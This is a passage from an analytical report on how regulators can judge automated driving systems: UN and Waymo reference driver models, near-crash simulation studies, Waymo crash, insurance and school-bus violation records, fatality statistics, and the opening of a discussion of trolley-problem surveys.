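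The formula can be stricter than the model. Suppose the lanes are 3.5 m wide, the cars are 1.9 m wide, and the other car moves sideways at 1 m/s. It needs about 0.7 seconds to get from the point where the model's clock starts to the point where the formula applies, and a gap of 20 m shrinks to just under 13 m in that time. The formula requires the ADS to avoid this crash, although the model's driver couldn't. This fits the United Nations' expectation that automated systems will be able to prevent some crashes that are unpreventable by human standards. Because the formula can be stricter, the model mostly matters in cases that the formula doesn't cover, such as a car that brakes while it is cutting in.

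### The Fuzzy Safety Model

The second model in the regulation is the Fuzzy Safety Model. Fuzzy logic replaces "safe" and "unsafe" with a score between 0 and 1, so the model can brake gently for a slight danger and harder for a greater one. It can react before another car leaves the middle of its lane. If the other car is moving sideways towards the model's path, the model calculates whether that car would reach the path before the model's car has passed. If so, the model calculates two scores from the distance between the cars and their speeds.

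The proactive score measures whether the gap would be long enough if the other car braked hard, much like the safe following distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). It can lead to comfortable braking, up to 4 m/s². The critical score measures whether a crash is imminent at the present speeds, and raises the braking from 4 m/s² towards a maximum of 6 m/s². At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the critical score starts to rise when the gap falls below 20 m and reaches its maximum at about 16 m. The model's reaction time is 0.75 seconds.

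The two models can behave very differently. Suppose the model's car is doing 30 m/s (67 mph) and a car 60 m ahead in the next lane, doing 20 m/s, starts to drift towards its path at 25 cm per second. With the same lanes as before, the cars are 1.6 m apart sideways, a distance the drifting car would cover in 6.4 seconds. If both cars are 4.5 m long, the faster one needs 6.9 seconds to pass completely, so the paths conflict. A 60 m gap is far too short for the proactive score at these speeds, so the Fuzzy Safety Model starts braking towards 4 m/s² after 0.75 seconds. The first model waits until the gap is down to 20 m, about 4 seconds after the drift began.

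Early braking looks sensible if the drifting car continues into the lane, but if the car was only wandering, the model has braked quite sharply on a motorway unnecessarily. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, a study by the model's developers, applied both UN models to drone recordings of ordinary motorway traffic. It found that the Fuzzy Safety Model often reacted to vehicles that never crossed the lane marking, according to a later study by Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman.

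The United Nations lets an assessor use either model as guidance. The same crash can therefore count as preventable under one and unpreventable under the other, and a manufacturer would prefer the model under which more crashes count as unpreventable.

### Thirty-eight near-crashes

Ordinary traffic can't show how the models perform in an emergency. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025), in *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, therefore tested them on near-crashes, and found no earlier study that had. They used data from SHRP2, an American project that recorded the everyday driving of more than 3,000 volunteers for up to three years. From 685 cut-in events, they selected 38 near-crashes. In each, the driver braked rather than steered and wasn't distracted, and the video was clear enough for the researchers to reconstruct both cars' movements.

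The method is counterfactual simulation, which replays a real event with one thing changed. Olleja and colleagues found the moment when each driver began to slow down and replaced everything the driver did after that with driving at a constant speed. They then used each model to control that car, while the other car always followed its recorded path. When the controlled car did not brake at all, 24 of the 38 events ended in a crash.

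| Compared with the human driver | First UN model | Fuzzy Safety Model |
|---|---|---|
| Braked earlier | 7 | 28 |
| Braked later, no crash | 24 | 10 |
| Braked later and crashed | 3 | 0 |
| Did not brake | 4 | 0 |
| Median difference in timing | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |

The first model braked later than the human in 27 of the 34 events in which it braked, and crashed in three events in which the human hadn't. None of the four events in which it didn't brake ended in a crash. In all three crashes, the other car was moving sideways quite fast. The model's delay is always 1.15 seconds, but a human driver reacts sooner than that when a car lunges sideways. With the lane and car widths used above, a car drifting at 0.5 m/s is 15 cm over the line when the model's delay ends, while one moving at 1.5 m/s is 1.3 m over it.

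The human drivers seem to have anticipated the other car's move fairly early. In 63% of the events, they had begun to slow down while the other car was still entirely in its own lane, compared with 35% for the first model and 71% for the Fuzzy Safety Model. But the Fuzzy Safety Model braked more than 2 seconds earlier than the human in five events, and in one it braked for a car that was still two lanes away.

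### A test that is too lax or too strict

If a regulator used the first model as the pass mark, the model's three crashes would count as unpreventable. An ADS could then pass despite having the same crashes, which ordinary drivers, a third of them under 25, had avoided. Olleja and colleagues conclude that the model is neither competent nor careful.

The Fuzzy Safety Model could make the test too strict. Suppose a car in the next lane drifts towards the line, straightens up, and two seconds later swerves across it. The model starts braking at the first drift and has dropped back by the time the car crosses. A competent human ignores the drift, as nearly everyone does, and can't stop in time. The test would then wrongly class the crash as one that a human could have prevented.

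The second error seems much less serious than the first, because it holds the ADS to more than the human standard, and a machine with better sensors and faster reactions may well be able to meet it. But developers may copy the model, since the simplest way to match its results is to brake when it brakes. A car that slows sharply whenever a vehicle in the next lane wobbles is unpleasant to ride in and hard for the driver behind to predict. A test that counts only crashes with the car in front wouldn't penalise this, so regulators who use a cautious model would need a separate check for unnecessary braking in ordinary traffic.

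An ADS that can steer around the other car may react later than the model and still be safe, so the fair comparison is between outcomes. But a regulator still needs the model's timing to be realistic, because the timing determines which crashes count as preventable. Olleja and colleagues want researchers to make future models account for urgency, for instance through the other car's sideways speed, and to check them against crashes as well as near-crashes.

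They also suggest using comfort zone boundaries, the distances or times at which drivers start to feel uncomfortable and act. These could stop a model from braking too early while still making it react in time. They had proposed this in 2023 for a car overtaking a cyclist, but they think it needs more research before it can work across scenarios. The UN models don't apply to that case, because the regulation covers only roads without cyclists.

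The study covers only 38 events, all from one country and one kind of conflict. It does not test how the UN models handle a car ahead that brakes suddenly or leaves the lane to reveal a slower one. Poor video, particularly at night, made some of the reconstructed positions uncertain. Olleja and colleagues also assumed that the driver was reacting to the car cutting in, but something else in the traffic may have prompted the braking. They counted a driver as reacting once the car was slowing at 0.2 m/s², which may only mean that the driver had eased off the accelerator, so the human reactions may look slightly earlier than under a stricter definition.

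The sample also makes the human drivers look better, because it includes only near-crashes and so leaves out anyone who reacted too late and crashed. This bias is limited, since only three of the original 685 events were crashes. The comparison is also biased toward the Fuzzy Safety Model, because the other car cut in during every event, so early braking always looked justified. The study therefore can't measure how often the model would brake unnecessarily, which is the main complaint against the model.

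### Waymo's model of an attentive driver

The hardest part of modelling a driver's reaction is deciding when the reaction time begins. In a laboratory, the experimenter measures the time from a light turning red until the driver brakes. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) explains that real traffic often has no such starting point. A car two lengths ahead may slow a little, then a little more, and then stop. The first UN model starts timing when a vehicle reaches a fixed distance from the lane centre, while the American robotaxi operator Waymo starts when events begin to contradict what the driver expected.

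Waymo's NIEON model ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict") represents a driver who is sober, awake and always looking at the danger. The driver expects other road users to carry on predictably and responds once enough evidence has built up against that expectation. Suppose, for illustration, that the driver responds when the evidence reaches 10 points. The evidence might grow by 20 points a second if the car ahead brakes violently, so that the driver responds in half a second, but by only 5 points a second if the car slows gently, so that the response takes two seconds. Waymo (2022) gives the same contrast between a lead vehicle that abruptly brakes hard and a situation that develops slowly.

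This avoids the fixed delay that caused the first UN model to crash, but it is harder for an outsider to check. Anyone can reproduce the 21 m in the example above with a calculator, and the code for the Fuzzy Safety Model is public. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* that applying NIEON to some scenarios requires expert judgement. If the experts work for the company whose vehicle is being tested, a regulator would want to see those judgements.

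NIEON sets a higher standard than any real driver meets, because everyone sometimes looks away from the road. Unlike the two UN models, it can also steer. The software simulates braking alone, swerving left and swerving right, then keeps whichever turns out best. This gives NIEON an advantage over a real driver, who has to choose without knowing the outcome.

Partly for this reason, Waymo doesn't require its system to beat NIEON in every simulation. It groups the scenarios by type of conflict and the other road user involved, and requires comparable or better results in each group. A single total could hide a weakness. Suppose an ADS avoids 95 of 100 simulated crashes and NIEON avoids 90. If all five of the ADS's crashes involved motorcycles and only one of NIEON's did, the ADS would be worse for motorcyclists despite its better total. Grouping by road user would reveal this, but it wouldn't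 reveal a single easily avoidable crash within a large group, which a strict reading of the UN approach would catch.

Kusano and colleagues collect scenarios from human crashes and near-crashes, from Waymo's own testing, and from experts who know the vehicle and its operating conditions. They run most of the scenarios in simulation, using sensor data that is either collected on test tracks and real roads or generated by a model of the sensors, and they validate the results with track tests. They don't weight the scenarios by how often each occurs, so the results can't predict how often the fleet will crash; only the fleet's driving record can show that. They also leave out sensor failures and other faults, which Waymo tests separately.

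### Sixteen conflicts from fatal crashes

Waymo has published a comparison of its own system with NIEON, based on fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. Researchers reconstructed the crashes and simulated what would have happened if Waymo's system or NIEON had been driving the vehicle that had to respond to somebody else's mistake. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 16 conflicts. NIEON reduced the risk of serious injury by 84% and Waymo's system reduced it by 93%, so less than half as much risk remained with Waymo's system as with NIEON.

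Scanlon and colleagues report that NIEON made five of the 16 collisions less severe and failed to improve one, which implies that it avoided the other ten. All 16 were fatal, so this is good evidence that NIEON drives better than an average driver and is a demanding standard. Waymo's system did no worse than NIEON in any of these collisions.

The comparison is weaker evidence about Waymo's safety in general. Sixteen conflicts from one American city are a small sample, and Waymo's employees built the reference model, ran the simulations and wrote the paper. Waymo had published NIEON's 84% by 2022, so the version of its system in the comparison is probably several years old. An independent body could repeat the work with other crashes and the current software, which would be much more useful to a regulator.

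Scanlon and colleagues distinguish between avoiding a conflict and avoiding a collision once a conflict has begun. Their simulations measure only the second, so a vehicle that got into twice as many conflicts could score just as well. The same limit applies to the UN models and to any other reference driver model that takes over only after a conflict has begun.

In June 2026, Waymo replaced part of this approach with a model called ReD, short for "reference driver", which it uses to assess how well its system avoids crashes (Waymo, 2026). *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) describes the work with Delft University of Technology that led to ReD. Four of the seven researchers work at Waymo. The researchers argue that earlier models cover only particular scenarios or one aspect of a driver's response, such as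 its timing.

Their model treats perceiving, deciding and acting as parts of one process. In active inference, a theory from neuroscience, people act to keep surprise low. A driver who isn't sure whether an oncoming car will turn across the road has to weigh several possible futures and choose a manoeuvre that is acceptable in most of them. Engadget's *Waymo made a virtual human driver to improve its robotaxis* describes the model as simulating how a driver updates beliefs and manages uncertainty about what others intend. The model could help with conflicts in which NIEON needs an expert to decide what counts as surprising. But a model that reproduces human hesitation more faithfully isn't automatically a better pass mark, since good drivers hesitate too and a regulator may not want to excuse that.

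### Models that learn from traffic

Engineers wrote the rules of the UN models by hand. Zhang, Wang and Shum (2026), in *Benchmarking Autonomous Vehicles*, propose learning a reference driver from data instead. They object that the hand-written models handle only one to three road users at a time and cover only safety, so a vehicle could do well on them while being slow, jerky and wasteful. They propose a "driver foundation model", a large neural network that would learn how people drive in many situations and answer questions about it.

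The data come from drones that hover over a stretch of road and film it from above. Software converts the video into the position and speed of every road user. By January 2026 the collection held more than 7.5 million trajectories, from residential streets, junctions, roundabouts, motorways and icy roads. Drones can film what is behind a lorry, which the sensors on a car can't detect.

A developer could describe a situation to the model, including the weather and the type of vehicle, and get back a reference path that a human might take. The model would also return the range of human behaviour in that situation, such as how hard people brake or how close they get, so the developer could check whether the ADS falls between, say, the 5th and 95th percentiles. It would identify what in the scene made people slow down. *Benchmarking Autonomous Vehicles* is a position paper, so it describes this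 design but reports no tests of a working model.

### Typical driving and good driving

A range of human behaviour includes a lot of bad driving. Many drivers in the Munich group's motorway recordings were speeding. If more than 5% of drivers are speeding, the 95th percentile of speed is above the limit, so an ADS could speed and still fall within the human range. On a road where 96% of drivers exceed the limit, an ADS that obeyed it would fall outside the range. More than a third of the recorded vehicles were also following too closely, so a gap at the 5th percentile would be too short.

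Collecting more data doesn't help, because more recordings of people speeding only show more precisely how much they speed. The objection applies less to comfort. Passengers are used to the way people normally brake and corner, so the typical range is a reasonable guide to what they will tolerate. It is also some guide to predictability, since other drivers expect what they usually see.

The recordings are also least informative about emergencies. Wang and colleagues point out that routine driving shows what people typically do, while only critical situations show the best they can do. Near-crashes are rare in drone video. Zhang and colleagues suggest generating artificial ones, but another model would then have to supply the drivers' behaviour, and that model would need its own validation.

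Models of typical drivers are useful for controlling the other cars in a simulated test, even though a reference driver should represent only good driving. An ADS has to cope with people who tailgate or cut in without looking, so a simulation containing only careful drivers would be too easy. Connected Automated Driving's *Bringing Human Behaviour into Automated Driving Validation* (2026) reports that the European project BERTHA has released open-source models of the diversity of human driving, which testers can use for this purpose.

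Researchers can select the drivers, as the Japanese experiments did by employing trained ones, or select recordings of good driving. *Competent Human Drivers Models for Assessment of Automated Vehicles*, a leaflet from the Dutch research organisation TNO, takes the second approach. It starts with what people in a place expect of a driver, such as obeying the rules, being polite and not holding others up. Engineers express each expectation mathematically, rank the expectations by importance, and set the values that correspond to competent driving. They can then train an ADS only on recordings that meet these criteria.

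For the car behind the cyclist, this might mean discarding every recorded pass closer than 1.5 m and learning from the rest how early good drivers move out and how long they wait. That seems a sensible use of the data, but it relies on the Highway Code for the 1.5 m figure. Where no such figure exists, someone has to decide what good driving is before using the data to describe it in detail.

Developers may not need human examples. Naiyan Wang (2026) argues in *DriveZero* that systems that imitate people are limited by the quality of the driving they copy. Wang's team trained software by trial and error (reinforcement learning) in simulations built from recorded traffic. On nuPlan, a benchmark for planning software, it outscored a replay of the original human driving on all three sets of test scenarios. Part of the comparison is unfair to the humans, because in some tests the surrounding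 traffic reacts to the vehicle, and a replayed driver can't respond when the traffic departs from the recording. Still, an ADS trained this way could score higher than its human reference on nuPlan's formula, and a regulator would then have to decide whether that formula describes good driving.

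## What do records of crashes and violations show?

Records from public roads can show how often a fleet gets into conflicts. A simulation with a reference driver model can't, because it starts once a conflict has begun. The records also include situations that no tester thought of. Nearly all the public evidence from the United States concerns Waymo, because it is the only operator there that publishes its driverless mileage. There is strong evidence that its cars crash less often than human drivers, but its record on violations is less reassuring and much harder to measure.

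### Waymo's own comparison

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company takes its crash data from the reports that American operators must file with the road safety agency NHTSA, and compares them with police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the same areas.

| Crashes involving | Expected at human rates | Waymo | Difference |
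|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | about 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| An airbag deployment | about 437 | 80 | −82% |
| A serious injury or death | about 58 | 3 | −95% |
| An injured pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| An injured cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |

Waymo adjusts the human crash rates by leaving out freeways, where its cars have driven little, and giving more weight to the parts of each city where they drive most. It also raises the human injury crash rate, because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that increase, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes that deploy airbags or cause serious injuries, which probably makes human drivers look slightly better than they are. It can't adjust for the time of day, because nobody publishes human mileage by the hour.

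An earlier version of the analysis, published in 2025, covered 56.7 million miles to January of that year. Waymo reported 92% fewer crashes with injured pedestrians, 82% fewer with injured cyclists and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections. The mileage has since grown almost fivefold and the results have hardly changed, so the early results were probably not due to luck or easy streets.

The reduction is smallest for rear-end crashes, probably because a car has limited influence over the driver behind it. Waymo's cars had 88 rear-end crashes with injuries, against an expected 169.

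Waymo chose the methods and did the calculations, but the law requires it to report crashes, and anyone can download the data and repeat the work. The figure for serious injuries is the most fragile. Waymo classes a crash as serious only if a police report confirms it, and marks the case "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. Two more serious cases would change the reduction from 95% to 91%.

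### An outside count of the same kind of crash

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made its own comparison. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with 1,692 reports to NHTSA from all operators between July 2021 and December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents that happened off public roads, weren't really crashes or occurred while a human was driving, along with two that lacked descriptions. This left 736 incidents.

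Many of these crashes were trivial. Operators had to report even scratches that no ordinary driver would mention to the police, so the researchers read every description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes. Driverless Waymo cars accounted for 64 of those, over about 50 million miles.

That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers. The human figure comes from police records in Arizona, California and Texas and from federal mileage estimates, again excluding freeways. The researchers didn't add unreported human crashes because their question already accounts for them. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 3% higher in Austin, but Waymo had only two crashes there.

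San Francisco shows how much depends on the human comparison group.

| Injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco | Human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's comparison | 6.71 | 0.67 | −90% |
| IIHS comparison | 1.27 | 0.31 | −76% |

Waymo's estimate of the human crash rate is five times as high as the IIHS estimate. The correction for unreported crashes explains some of this difference. Geography probably explains much of the rest, because Waymo weights its figure towards the dense streets its cars use, while the IIHS area includes Oakland and other parts of the Bay Area where Waymo didn't operate. Waymo's area is the better match in principle, but the IIHS figure is useful as a cautious estimate, and Waymo's own crash rate is still far below it.

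The operators write the crash descriptions, which could bias any study that relies on them. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) had a language model read the same kind of reports. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other party, but the model identified this from the description in only 7. Jang therefore used the contact points to study rear-end crashes. Among the more severe ones, driverless vehicles hit the car in front about once for every eight times they were hit from behind. For human drivers, the ratio is one to one. So the finding that these vehicles rarely run into others does not depend on how their operators describe the crashes.

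Early automated vehicles had a reputation for being struck from behind. Teoh and colleagues found that driverless Waymo cars were struck from behind 40% less often per mile than human drivers, but there were only 13 such crashes, so the difference could be due to chance. The cars had three crashes with cyclists, which is 19% above the human rate, but the true rate could be anywhere from 62% below the human rate to almost four times as high. Waymo's larger record is much better evidence on cyclists, with 9 injury crashes compared with 65 expected at the human rate. Neither source shows how closely the cars pass cyclists when there is no crash.

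### Insurance claims

Waymo and the reinsurance company Swiss Re counted liability claims, which are demands for compensation from people who hold Waymo responsible for damage or injury. Waymo's cars drove 25.3 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Human Progress reports nine claims for property damage, where human drivers would have had 78, and two for bodily injury, where they would have had 26, reductions of 88% and 92%. The human figures come from Swiss Re's data on more than 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles.

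Claims are a rough measure of fault, because they mostly exclude crashes that other people cause. Using them also avoids having to decide which scratches count as a crash. But there were only two injury claims, so the true reduction could be as low as about 72% from random variation alone. Both claims were also still open when the study came out.

The study also used a stricter comparison group. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a review for insurers, describes this group as human-driven vehicles with modern driver assistance. Waymo (2024) reported 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than for these newer cars. Better brakes and sensors on ordinary cars therefore explain little of Waymo's advantage.

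### Average drivers and empty cars

All three studies compare Waymo with human drivers in general, including drunk and distracted ones. Teoh and colleagues note that a crash rate below that of human drivers in general doesn't make a fleet "safe", and British law sets a higher standard than the average human driver. A direct comparison with sober, attentive drivers would require data on their mileage as well as their crashes, and nobody has measured that mileage.

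Waymo's injury crash rate is 18% of the human average. For careful drivers to have a lower rate, everyone else would have to cause more than 82% of all injury crashes. That seems unlikely, but we can't rule it out without the missing mileage data. The same reasoning would not show that a fleet with a crash rate only 20% below average was probably safer than careful drivers.

Empty cars also complicate the comparison. A human-driven car always has at least one person in it who could be injured, but 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS count had nobody on board. Using data from several operators, Jang found that 28% of driverless vehicles' crashes injured someone, compared with 66% of human drivers' crashes. The share was 44% for driverless vehicles with passengers, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap with human drivers.

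Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that its reduction in airbag crashes is just as large. This answer is convincing about crash rates, but Teoh and colleagues note that the number of people hurt also depends on how much traffic the robotaxis add, since an empty car driving to its next passenger still uses the road.

### Other operators

Outsiders can't calculate crash rates for American companies other than Waymo. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), operators have to report crashes but not miles. The researchers counted 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise, 10 for Zoox and 10 for everyone else, including crashes with a human supervisor on board. Whether ten crashes is a good record depends on the mileage, since the crash rate would be 100 times higher over 500,000 miles than over 50 million.

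Cruise, which belonged to General Motors, published some mileage figures for California. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared Cruise with Waymo in San Francisco and found that Cruise's driverless cars had more crashes per mile, but each company had driven at most about a million driverless miles. Cruise stopped driverless operations in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path.

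Jang's study avoids the need for mileage data by comparing the mix of crashes rather than their rate. Driverless vehicles of all companies had relatively few single-vehicle crashes and few crashes while turning across oncoming traffic. But a fleet could have an unusual mix of crashes and still crash far too often, so this comparison can't replace mileage data. Teoh and colleagues want every operator to report its miles by month and location. Until that happens, the good results apply only to Waymo, and a regulator has no reason to extend them to another company's software.

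### Stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights to pick up or drop off children. In September 2025, a television station in Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around one (WBHM, *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*). NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

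The school district in Austin then documented 19 cases and asked Waymo to stop operating when children were travelling. NHTSA wrote to ask whether the company had done so. In December, Waymo recalled the software on more than 3,000 vehicles. It had already installed a fix by 17 November.

Violations continued, and NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from America's transport accident investigators, describes one on 12 January. An empty Waymo car stopped for a bus in Austin and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. Five human drivers also passed the stopped bus, four of them before the Waymo car moved off.

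On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a further inquiry into whether the fix had worked. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, and NHTSA noted that most of the incidents it knew of happened after the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Schools in Atlanta had recorded six more incidents. At the beginning of December, the inquiry was still at an early stage, and NHTSA had not concluded that the fix failed.

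Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) adds that the agency is keeping the total number confidential. It also quotes Waymo's reply that it has made significant improvements and received no citations since March. The lack of citations is limited evidence of improvement, because the period includes the summer holidays and a citation requires someone to notice the violation and act on it.

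Nobody has published how many stopped buses Waymo's cars met, so the 19 violations in Austin could represent one bus in ten or one in a thousand. There is no equivalent rate for human drivers either. A rate per mile would not help, because it would include miles on which the cars met no stopped bus. For the same reason, formalised rules for stop signs need to count only the vehicles that reach one.

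### Recalls, emergency vehicles and notices from the police

Waymo recalled its software over other faults in 2026. One could make a car slow down and then drive into standing water on a higher-speed road. NHTSA recorded that by 20 April Waymo had updated its maps and tightened its weather restrictions, but was still developing a permanent fix. Another could let a car enter a closed construction zone on a freeway and continue at speed. NHTSA recorded that Waymo had restricted freeway driving while it worked on a fix.

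In both cases, the company sensibly reduced the risk by limiting the conditions in which its vehicles operate. But the freeway fault would not have affected Waymo's and the IIHS's crash comparisons, because they include no freeway mileage.

Crash records omit obstruction of emergency vehicles unless there is a collision. If a robotaxi blocks a narrow street and delays an ambulance by two minutes, the patient may be worse off, but there is no crash to report and no insurance claim. When the head of NHTSA complained in July 2026 of a "clear pattern" of interference, no one had published how often it happened per mile or per encounter.

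Police have also had trouble penalising driverless cars, since traffic tickets usually go to a person. California addressed this with Assembly Bill 1777, passed in 2024. Since July 2026, an officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law has been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer. The manufacturer must pass the notice on to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, which controls the manufacturer's permit. This gives the regulator a record of violations that caused no harm, but only those that an officer sees.

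### Why a fleet can crash less and still break rules

Most violations do not lead to a crash. Suppose, for illustration, that one in every 10,000 illegal passes of a school bus injures a child. The 25 passes recorded in Austin and Atlanta would then be expected to cause 0.0025 injuries. Waymo's record contains 183 injury crashes, so even a hundred times as many violations would not noticeably change its crash rate. The rule exists because when a pass does injure someone, the victim is likely to be a small child, and saving time does not plausibly justify passing a stopped bus.

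The fleet's advantage in crashes also comes from situations other than stopping for school buses. Automated driving avoids many of the crashes that human drivers have at intersections because it eliminates drunk driving, phone use at the wheel and running red lights, but this doesn't help a car recognise a school bus's stop arm.

Human errors are also more scattered. A police officer can correct one driver in Austin who misunderstands the school bus law, but if Waymo's software misreads a stop arm, up to 3,000 cars may make the same mistake every school day. In principle, an update can also correct all of them overnight, which no campaign aimed at human drivers could do. The incidents after 17 November suggest that this is difficult in practice, especially when a remote assistant can give the wrong answer.

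Smart Cities Dive quotes Jonathan Adkins, who heads the association of American state highway safety offices, arguing that people should judge the technology by data from millions of miles and not by "a single viral video". He is right that one video can't establish a crash rate. But the Atlanta video prompted an investigation into a fault that turned out to affect the whole fleet, and no crash statistic had revealed it. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions in the school bus incidents, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its*.

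A low crash rate can also hide doubtful driving in the crashes that do happen. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school, causing minor injuries. According to NHTSA's summary, it was drop-off time, and other children and a crossing guard were nearby. In the crash record, this is one injury among 183, and the average doesn't show whether a careful driver would have been going more slowly on that street.

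### How many miles without a death?

Deaths matter most, and they are the hardest outcome to measure. If a fleet's true rate is r deaths per mile, the chance of no deaths in N miles is e^(−rN), which falls to 5% when rN is 3. So if a fleet has driven N miles without a death, we can be 95% confident that its rate is below 3/N.

Americans suffered 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles in 2025, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026).

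| Miles driven without a death | Upper limit on deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 300 |
| 50 million | 6 |
| 273 million | 1.1 |

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the reports up to the end of 2024, when Waymo had driven about 50 million driverless miles. On its own, that shows only that the rate was below 6 per 100 million miles, a limit more than five times the national figure. Showing that the rate is no higher than the national figure would take 273 million miles without a fatal crash, or 303 million using the estimate of 0.99 for the first three months of 2026 in NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026).

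Waymo's cars have now driven almost 273 million miles, but the formula applies only if nobody has died in a crash involving one of them, whoever was to blame. With one death, the requirement rises to about 431 million miles. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately, because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant result. Even a fleet twice as safe as the national average would have only a 22% chance of driving 273 million miles without a death, because 1.5 deaths would be expected over that distance.

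The number of miles needed also depends on the comparison group. The national rate counts people killed on all roads, while Teoh and colleagues' data count vehicles in fatal crashes on city roads other than freeways, about 2.2 per 100 million miles. Against that rate, 136 million miles without a fatal crash would be enough.

### Too late for a first approval

Comparing crash rates takes far less driving than comparing death rates, but the results still come too late to help with a first approval. By the end of 2022, Waymo had driven about 850,000 driverless miles in the IIHS data, with one police-reportable crash. Human drivers in the same cities would have had three or four over that distance. A fleet only as safe as the average human would still have had one crash or none about 13% of the time. The evidence became convincing only with the tens of millions of miles that followed, all driven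 among the public.

This is one reason Britain chose behavioural principles over a numerical target. A crash record also reflects how past software drove. Waymo combines its driverless miles across software versions because splitting them would leave too few to analyse. Recent miles make up most of the total, but the record is still weak evidence about an update released last week.

### Earlier signals

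Minor collisions and near-crashes happen more often than severe crashes, so it takes far fewer miles to measure their rates. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) reported on 6.1 million miles of automated driving with trained operators on board, which was enough to detect moderate to large differences in the rate of low-severity collisions but not of severe ones. Near-crashes are even more frequent than minor collisions. If good drivers had one every 20,000 miles, for example, they would have about 20 in 400,000 miles, and a fleet that had only five in a supervised trial of that length would clearly be doing better.

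Minor events may not predict serious ones. In the human figures that Waymo uses, about one injury crash in 18 involves a serious injury or death, compared with about one in 61 for Waymo's own cars. Applying the human ratio to Waymo's injury crashes would give an estimate of about ten serious crashes, when there were three. That estimate would make Waymo look worse than it was, but the same method would understate the danger of a fleet that brakes well in town and misjudges fast roads.

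Hard braking is easy to count, but the count is difficult to interpret. Braking at 6 m/s² is right when a child is in the way, but doing so for a plastic bag needlessly puts the driver behind at risk. A low count may mean that the car anticipates hazards or fails to detect them. A developer who knows that the regulator is counting can also lower the number by making the car brake later and more gently than it should. The count is useful only if someone records the cause of each event and whether the car could have avoided braking hard, for instance by slowing down when a bicycle was still 40 m ahead.

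Violations can also be an early signal, because testers can create situations where a rule applies. The 3/N formula works for encounters as well as miles. If an ADS encounters 500 stopped school buses on a test track and in simulation, in varied light, traffic and road layouts, and remains stopped for every one, its failure rate in such conditions is below 0.6% with 95% confidence. A company could run that test, with its remote assistants taking part, before its first driverless trip.

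## Can public opinion about unavoidable crashes set the standard?

Testers can park a school bus on a track 500 times to see how a car responds, but they can't test its choice of victim that way. Traffic law also offers little guidance on whom a car should hit if it has to hit someone, so some researchers have proposed asking the public.

### From trolley to car

The proposal grew out of a thought experiment that the philosopher Philippa Foot published in 1967. A trolley's brakes fail, and the driver can carry on and kill five workmen or steer onto another track and kill one. In a second case, a surgeon can save five patients by killing another patient for organs. Most people would let the driver turn but would stop the surgeon, although each would trade one life for five. Philosophers use such pairs to identify what matters besides the number of deaths. In a later version, a bystander can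 stop the trolley only by pushing a large man off a bridge. *A Study of Common Principles for Decision-Making in Moral Dilemmas* cites a survey in which 89% of respondents would sacrifice one person for five in the original case, but only 12% would push the man.

The philosopher Jason Millar's "tunnel problem" adapts the trolley problem to driverless cars. A child wanders in front of a tunnel on a single-lane mountain road, and the car must either kill the child or swerve into the wall and kill its occupant. Millar's suggestion, described on the blog Practical Ethics, was to let buyers choose their own car's ethics, which would give the child no say.

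The lawyer Bryant Walker Smith raised a similar case in 2012 to show engineers that there isn't always one right answer. By late 2014, journalists, regulators and academics were asking him "who to kill" more often than anything else. In Robohub's *Slow down that runaway ethical trolley* (2015), he complained that one influential working group had briefly listed the trolley problem among the biggest barriers to full automation.

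### The car people want others to buy

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online surveys, each of 182 to 451 Americans. In the first, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second, average approval was 23% when the sacrifice would save one pedestrian.

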